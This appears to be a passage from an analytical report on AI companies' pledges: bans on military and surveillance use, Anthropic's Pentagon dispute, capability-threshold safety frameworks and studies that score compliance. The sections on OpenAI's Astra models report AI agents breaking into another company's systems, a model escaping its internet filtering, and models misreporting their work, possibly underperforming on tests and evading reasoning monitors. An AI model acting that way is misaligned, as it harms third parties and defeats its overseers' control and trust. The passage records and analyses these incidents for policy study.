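OpenAI's usage policy once prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. This wording was in force by spring 2023 and, unlike Google's list, did not follow a public dispute over a contract. According to The Independent's *OpenAI*, it ruled out use by the US Department of Defense.

OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy on 10 January 2024, and The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change two days later. The new policy still banned using the service to harm oneself or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. Under this narrower ban, an army could use ChatGPT for paperwork, logistics or planning without breaking an explicit rule, but not to develop a weapon.

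A spokesperson told Verdict that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure widely used open-source software. The company said it was unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. If it did not, OpenAI had permitted a banned use before changing the text. The work was a reasonable case for a defensive cybersecurity exception, since few people who object to military AI would object to fixing security flaws in public software. That exception would have solved the problem, but OpenAI removed the whole military category. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on systems for defending against drones.

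Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the language of the remaining ban vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it. She and another critic also pointed to OpenAI's close ties with Microsoft, a large defence contractor that resells OpenAI's tools.

### Facial recognition and the police

Three companies restricted sales of facial recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd. Researchers had already found that some of these programs made far more mistakes on women with darker skin, and campaigners feared wrongful arrests.

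Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, told Congress on 8 June that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. He also opposed using any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology and said it hoped this would give Congress time to write rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 11 June that the company would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

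The promises affected the companies' sales differently. Smith said Microsoft was not selling facial recognition to US police departments at the time, so its promise changed nothing at first, though it may have prevented later sales. Amazon did have police customers, and a sheriff's office in Oregon that had used its Rekognition program for years said it would stop. But police could still buy facial recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI, which had made no such promise, so the announcements may have moved some sales to other companies without reducing police use by the same amount.

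Later disputes were about the wording. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British journalism group, reported that IBM had won a £54.7 million contract to develop a biometrics platform for the UK Home Office, including a system for matching photographs of faces. Human rights campaigners said this contradicted the 2020 letter. IBM replied that the platform was not general-purpose facial recognition and could not be used for mass surveillance, because it compared photographs with a database and did not process live video. Both descriptions can be accurate, because IBM had promised to give up a broad product and to oppose certain uses, and neither promise clearly covered a system built for one customer.

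Amazon extended its moratorium in 2021 until further notice. In January 2024 FedScoop, a news site about government technology, reported that the US Justice Department had disclosed an FBI project using Rekognition. Amazon said the disclosure did not show a breach, because Rekognition also identifies objects and the moratorium covered only police use of its face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Amazon's 2020 announcement was broader, referring to facial recognition technology in general.

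Microsoft's promise was also narrow, naming police departments but not federal agencies. Within a week, the American Civil Liberties Union published emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration between 2017 and 2019. Those attempts came before the promise and so did not breach it, but the promise would not have covered them anyway. Congress has not passed the law that Smith set as his condition, so the promise has no set end date.

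### What Anthropic's policy prohibited

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had more detailed bans. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, prohibited customers from producing or designing weapons, and from tracking people's location or communications without their consent. It named facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications". It also barred police forces from using Claude for almost anything except office work and finding missing persons.

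Gizmodo later described the policy as broader than competitors', with fewer exceptions. OpenAI's policy, for example, restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might still allow monitoring that a government had legally authorised.

Anthropic's policy allowed the company to agree on different limits with certain governments if it judged the safeguards adequate. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies, and says that the bans on weapons and domestic surveillance remain. Readers of the public policy therefore can't tell exactly what a government customer may do.

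Anthropic has since tightened some of its bans and loosened others, changes that a count of withdrawn pledges would miss. Its current *Usage Policy* explicitly prohibits targeting, fire control and fitting weapons to drones. Anthropic has also replaced the near-total ban on police use with bans on particular uses, such as deciding whom to investigate or arrest, and on any police application that violates civil liberties.

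### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused on 26 February to give up two limits:

- Claude was not to be used for mass surveillance within the United States. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.
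- Claude was not to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human being involved. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but said current models were not reliable enough.

These limits are much narrower than the public policy. They allow intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, for which the Pentagon was already using Claude. The limit on weapons also depends on the technology's reliability, so Anthropic could lift it later without contradicting its reasons.

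Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to drop Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force the company to remove its safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He also promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it dropped Claude.

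On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic received the letter the next day and announced it would sue. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, not everything defence contractors did with it.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could fail soldiers at a critical moment. In a CNBC interview relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. "Well, who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons ..." he asked. He was objecting to a wider set of bans than the two limits Amodei defended, so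 the two men were partly describing different disputes.

Two courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law that the Pentagon had used | A military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
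| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

Even the California ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Judge Rita Lin objected to the government using a contract dispute to punish the company more widely.

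The appeals court relied partly on two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that a possible operation would break the company's terms of use. Amodei had said in February that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude after delivery. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

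The appeals ruling keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

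### What Anthropic's refusal cost and what it achieved

Anthropic is the only one of these companies known to have kept a ban under a direct threat from a government. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the lost contract was worth up to $200 million, but that the company says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business. No court has confirmed that estimate. If it is roughly right, most of the cost came from the exclusion rather than the lost contract. The government in effect penalized Anthropic for keeping its promise, much as Mato Grosso's tax law penalized the soy traders, who left their pact within days.

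Anthropic could afford to behave differently. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so investors were evidently willing to fund a company the Pentagon had excluded. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in. The ruling may discourage other companies from making such promises. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

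It's harder to say whether the refusal reduced the uses that worried Anthropic. No public evidence shows that the military has used Claude for either purpose, but outsiders can't inspect classified networks. The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. Neither report is evidence of a breach, since Anthropic's two limits allow many other military uses. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". If the Pentagon buys the same abilities from a competitor with looser terms, Anthropic will have kept its promise without changing how much surveillance or autonomous weaponry the government uses.

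### Comparing the cases

These six promises can't be used to estimate how often such promises fail, because they are known mainly from news coverage. Reporters notice companies that abandon a promise or fight over one, but rarely those that quietly turn customers away for years, so a list of news stories will tend to contain too many failures. It may also miss some. A reporter noticed within two days that OpenAI had deleted a ban, but a little-known company could do the same and go unnoticed for longer, or forever. Estimating a failure rate would require a list of promises drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

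The last column of the table shows what came before each outcome, which was not necessarily its cause.

| Promise | How long it held | Outcome by November 2026 | Pressure before the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | 6 years 8 months, to February 2025 | Withdrawn | Rivals' defence work and a new US administration |
| OpenAI: no military use | At least 9 months, to January 2024 | Narrowed to a ban on harm, including weapons | Opportunities for defence work, including with DARPA |
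| IBM: no general-purpose facial recognition | Since June 2020 | No announced withdrawal; critics allege a conflict with a 2023 contract | A large government contract |
| Amazon: no police use of facial recognition | Since June 2020 | Extended indefinitely, later described more narrowly | No national law, and questions about an FBI project |
| Microsoft: no facial recognition for US police departments | Since June 2020 | No announced withdrawal | Little at first, since it had no such sales |
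| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Since at least June 2024, under broader bans | No known breach; excluded from Pentagon contracts | Threats from the Pentagon, then exclusion |

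## AI developers' promises to withhold dangerous models

Google's list and Anthropic's two limits ruled out certain uses regardless of what a model could do. Developers have also promised to withhold a model, or stop developing it, if its dangerous abilities pass a stated level, called a capability threshold, and their safeguards are not good enough. These abilities include helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-protected computer systems and speeding up AI research.

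A developer can release a dangerous model and still keep such a promise if it judges its safeguards adequate. It breaks the promise only if the model has passed the threshold and the safeguards fall short, and the developer normally judges both.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a framework for measuring and limiting severe risks. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, taking advice from governments "as appropriate". *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.ai among the signers. More organisations had joined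 by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### From the threshold to the release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such a promise works. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for AI abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. An ability is High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

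OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, approves the description of the danger behind each threshold. OpenAI chooses the areas and wording of its promise, so it decides what the promise leaves out. For example, it removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, and the framework doesn't define how many systems count as "many".

OpenAI then runs automated tests on the model, using scores chosen in advance to suggest when a threshold is near. Experts can follow up with slower studies. Testers are supposed to draw out as much ability as a determined attacker could. Under the framework, even their best result counts as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

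Tests of the same model can give conflicting results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the safety document for two models that OpenAI released in November 2026, describes an example from biology. OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress since the previous model, but two outside evaluators found otherwise: Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz suspects that it did worse on some tests than it could have. If so, a model could cross a threshold without the tests showing it.

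Next, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has reached the threshold. The test scores alone don't determine the decision, because the group weighs all the evidence and can ask for more research first.

If the model has reached a threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework doesn't say how small the remaining risk must be. AI Lab Watch concluded in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards say almost nothing about how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

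Test results can't settle the matter without such a standard. In one set of tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, such as programs that watch for misuse and restrictions on risky accounts, but somebody still has to decide whether the combination is good enough.

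Finally, OpenAI decides whether to release, restrict or withhold the model. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees their decision. The framework provides for outside testers when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available, but gives them no veto. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage of development and release, but says only that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

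### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise was more direct. In September 2023, the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The policy required a set of safeguards for each level of model ability. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set in place before a model reached the corresponding level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

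Anthropic removed this promise after two years and five months, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company published the new text, so it withdrew the promise rather than breaching it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and a system of risk reports with rules for outside review. Anthropic (2026) said these measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and they may well do so. Outsiders could learn more from a detailed risk report than from the old policy, but publishing one doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop.

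The policy has also changed more often over time. The changelog of its July 2026 version lists nine versions, five of them dated between February and July 2026. Some revisions may have been minor or may have made the policy stricter, but an outsider who wants to hold Anthropic to a commitment must first work out which version applied.

Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, and the new policy did not change their text. But the Seoul promise depends on the thresholds in each company's own framework, so a company can change what the promise requires by rewriting its framework, without openly leaving the agreement.

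### What happens if rivals go ahead

OpenAI's framework also lets the company weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

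This is a stricter test than Joseph Rotblat applied to his vow of silence, since OpenAI can't invoke the clause merely because it suspects a rival of making progress. Even so, one careless developer could weaken many promises. Suppose that three developers have such a clause and their safeguards score 10, 9 and 8. If a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3, each of the others may lower its own to just above 3. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but once one poorly protected model is available, each developer can argue that releasing another would add little danger.

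In February 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said that it might adopt its own safeguards only if other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised in its framework that month to stop developing any model that would uniquely make a catastrophe possible, but the promise might not apply if a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible. xAI's framework of August 2025 relied heavily on how often its models answered dangerous requests. A low rate shows that the safeguards work in the test, but it doesn't show how dangerous the model would be without them.

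On 1 December 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards under which every company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models passed a set threshold. They said that OpenAI had paused training, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site. They did not specify who would enforce the standards. The proposal would rely partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders could not verify the figures the company published.

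### OpenAI's first model at the Critical level

OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) "a living document" and wrote it well before any of its models approached the Critical level. Under the April 2025 version, if a model reached that level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. AI Lab Watch pointed out that the framework did not yet specify those safeguards.

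On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks.

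Another event makes it harder to tell why OpenAI slowed down. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in, so the threshold may have had little to do with the pause.

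On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI judged the model's safeguards sufficient and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to expand access later for defensive work.

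Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the halt rule took effect and what counts as specifying a standard. On the reading most favourable to OpenAI, the rule took effect on 1 September, when the company decided that Astra was Critical. The announcement that day described the safeguards such a model needed against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. If that description counts as specifying a standard, OpenAI no longer had to halt anything.

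A critic could answer that the rule should have applied from 7 August. By then OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical and had published no Critical standard, yet some development continued. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced its conclusion about Astra. The announcement describes many safeguards and test results, but doesn't state a general standard that an outsider could apply to the next model. It links to the April 2025 framework, not to the update OpenAI had expected to make first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August.

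The public record doesn't show a clear breach. OpenAI had said only that it expected to update the framework, and the framework didn't require a halt for a model that might be Critical. But a rule that seemed to demand a complete halt led only to partial pauses, and OpenAI decided when the model had reached the threshold and when its safeguards were sufficient.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

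OpenAI paused work again in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that on 20 September a research model in training found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site. Since then it has trained such models without live internet access and built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

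Bloomberg reported in mid-November that training had "only recently resumed", which is hard to reconcile with an 11-day pause in September. Some of the work may have been paused for longer.

Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The company said the model was not as good as it wanted at staying within authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. This explanation concerns the model's conduct rather than a new level of ability. The framework does require protection against unauthorised actions by a Critical model, so the decision may have followed from the promise, but a business might hold back a product with these faults even without a promise.

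OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model was also rated Critical in cybersecurity. On most tests of whether it behaved as intended, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading programs that monitor a model's written reasoning. OpenAI reported these results itself. The company may have fixed the worst problems of GPT-6.1, but it published a comparison with GPT-6 instead, so outsiders can't tell how much the delay improved the model.

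### Delay, restricted release and non-use

Headlines about paused or withheld models can describe different things. In the table, a delay means the developer later resumed the work. A restricted release means some people can use the model, but not all of its abilities. Non-use means nobody outside the company gets the model.

| Decision in 2026 | What OpenAI or Anthropic held back | What followed | Type of restraint |
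|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer training pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks under stricter controls | Delay |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The whole run | Restarted on 28 August | Delay |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its most advanced cyber functions | Small group of testers first, wider access planned | Restricted release |
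| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Resumed, reportedly after 11 days | Delay |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole public release | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Non-use of one version |
| Anthropic's postponement | Early training of new advanced models | A six-week delay | Delay |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case of non-use, but a successor at the same cyber threshold replaced it within two months, so people waiting for a better Astra experienced a delay. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra could still have prevented harm if it was more likely than its successor to take unauthorised actions.

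If a model can find flaws in browsers, delaying its release by a few weeks may give software makers enough time to fix the flaws OpenAI reports. A delay is less useful if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime. Restricted release depends on keeping dangerous functions from the wrong users, so someone who gets past the safeguards or steals a copy of the model could undo it. Neither delay nor restricted release protects outsiders from what a model might do while the company is using it internally. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before OpenAI had released the models responsible.

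### How these promises compare with older ones

The AI promises differ from the dairy affidavits and the soy pact in several ways:

| | Dairy affidavits | Amazon soy pact | AI capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping the promise | Little or nothing for most farms | Apparently small until the tax law | Possibly very large |
| Who certifies compliance | The farmer | Traders, with satellites and auditors | Mostly the developer |
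| How a signer can leave | 30 days' notice | By announcing it | By rewriting the framework |
| How visible a breach is | Almost invisible | Usually visible | Hard to tell from a lawful release |
| Signers | Thousands of farms | Traders who bought about 90% of the region's soy | 16 companies at first |
| Effect of one defector | Slight | Some leakage | Possibly most of the harm |

Most dairy farmers gave up little by promising not to use rBST, but AI developers are building the models their promises cover and expect to profit from them. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and competing with Anthropic for business customers. However, the promises required little of the companies when they made them, because no model was near the highest thresholds. In this respect the promises resemble the emissions targets that companies set years ahead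 and later weakened. The number of companies that signed in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how many would stop once a valuable model was ready.

An AI developer that certifies a model as safe is making a less certain claim than a farmer who signs an affidavit that the cows have had no injections. The farmer knows whether they have, so a false statement is either a lie or carelessness. The developer can test a model honestly and still miss a dangerous ability or overestimate its safeguards. An auditor would therefore have to check whether the developer's assessment was correct, as well as whether it was honest. The soy traders had an easier task because they had satellite images.

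The right to revise also matters more for AI developers, because a developer can change the threshold, the tests or the required safeguards and still have a framework. A farmer who promises not to use rBST can leave the promise but can't redefine "rBST" while it is in force. Such changes may be reasonable for AI, because the science is new and a rule from 2023 could prove mistaken. But a developer has the strongest reason to change a threshold when a profitable model is about to reach it, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in that situation.

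The law now limits developers' freedom to change or ignore their promises a little. GovAI notes that developers' safety frameworks have formed a basis for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they may change it if they publish their reasons. Developers therefore face less legal risk if they weaken a promise openly instead of ignoring it, or if they keep their promises vague. The law may prevent some breaches but also encourage developers to promise less.

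A model's release is much easier to see than a hormone injection. Outsiders can test the released model, and the UK's AI Security Institute and several private evaluators had tested the Astra models. But to tell whether a release broke a promise, an observer would also need to know what the model could do without its safeguards and how well those safeguards worked, and most of that evidence is inside the company. Models that a developer uses only internally are even harder to observe.

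With so few signers, each developer's conduct matters more than a single farm's. Suppose five developers can build a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of releasing it without adequate safeguards in a given year. The chance of at least one such release is 41%. If four sign a promise that lowers their own chance to 2%, the chance of at least one release falls to 17%. If all four always keep the promise, a 10% chance remains from the developer that didn't sign. A promise among a few developers can therefore reduce the danger considerably, unless a release by the non-signer leads the others to weaken their safeguards.

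### Do the promises restrain developers?

OpenAI's conduct in August is the best evidence that promises to withhold dangerous models work. The company had defined a Critical level of cyber ability before it had a model that could reach it, and its staff tested Astra against that definition. OpenAI told the public within a day of its staff concluding that they could not rule out the Critical level. Without a written threshold, it could have called the same results a breakthrough in cybersecurity and kept to its schedule. OpenAI also matched its restrictions to the threshold, limiting the functions that made the model Critical and releasing the rest.

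OpenAI also reported that its caution caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. A written framework may have made the expense and delays easier to defend inside the company, because an employee who wants to delay a model has a stronger case if the company has already published the conditions under which it will wait.

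But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, which would have been just as strong without a framework. Its agents had just broken into another company's systems, and a second incident could have led to lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. The delays lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI restricted a few cyber functions but could still sell access to nearly everything else the model could do.

A pause by a developer that signed a promise is weak evidence that the promise worked, because a developer may slow down without a promise requiring it to. Anthropic postponed early training of new advanced models by six weeks after it had withdrawn its promise to pause, and said that it had decided this independently of any security incidents. OpenAI, which still had a rule requiring it to halt work in some circumstances, announced two training pauses that lasted two weeks and, reportedly, 11 days. The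 companies paused different kinds of work, so the lengths aren't directly comparable.

The most demanding promises had the least visible effect. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, and OpenAI's rule never led to a complete halt. OpenAI's threshold probably influenced how it tested, announced and restricted Astra more than whether it released the model. Passing a threshold did not lead any developer in these cases to permanently give up a model that it wanted to sell.

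AI self-improvement may be a harder test. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level in that area. The framework compares this level to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant. At the Critical level, a model could, for example, produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. The April 2025 framework requires a halt at that level too until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A Critical-level model would speed up OpenAI's own research, so the company would gain from using it even without releasing it, and would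 give up far more by halting than by limiting Astra's cyber functions.

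## Testing AI developers' pledges when signers and events are few

Most attempts to measure whether AI developers keep their pledges have scored what the companies publish. Testing whether a pledge stops a company from using a technology would take other data, and even good data on so few companies could leave the answer uncertain.

### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, covers eight commitments that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard the files needed to copy a model (its weights), and to mark AI-generated sound and pictures. None of the commitments requires a company to withhold a model.

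The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses didn't count. A company that did the work but published nothing about it scored zero, although only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting.

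On average, the companies met 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI met 25 (83%) and Apple met 4 (13%). Apple signed in July 2024, so it had about five months to publish evidence, while the other companies had at least 15. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the first group's business practices, which would be a form of self-selection.

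Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and pictures | 92% | Half the companies made no such models; the other half averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company described its models' abilities, which is also good marketing |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
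| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared it with the government |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk named in the commitment |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
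| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | The study gives both figures |

The two figures for model weights differ because of one company. The study's introduction lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, but the results table shows it with full marks. With only 16 companies, changing one score from zero to full marks raises the average by 6 points.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. They also recommend that commitments fit each company's business, since a promise to protect model weights means little to a company that builds few models. Finally, they recommend that companies let the public verify what they did, for example by publishing a report six months after signing. In that report, a company could also explain whether it had acted differently because of the promise.

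### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, using 65 weighted criteria that drew on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

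These scores describe the documents, not the companies' conduct. A company could earn credit for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers disclose in the paper that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as documents. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using company publications, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises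 companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

The reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. The institute publishes only their average grades, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed.

Rankings depend on what researchers measure. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' study of documents, but well below it in the broader index.

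Even counting the companies that published a framework, one of the simplest parts of the Seoul promise, gives an uncertain result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signers, including four that joined later, and 12 published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues name six signers that had published nothing, but IBM and Samsung are in neither group, so between 30% and 40% of signers failed to publish. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard that February and found that most of the original signers had not kept every part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI among them, although Stelling and colleagues count both among the 12 that published a framework.

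### Why a score is neither a breach rate nor an effect

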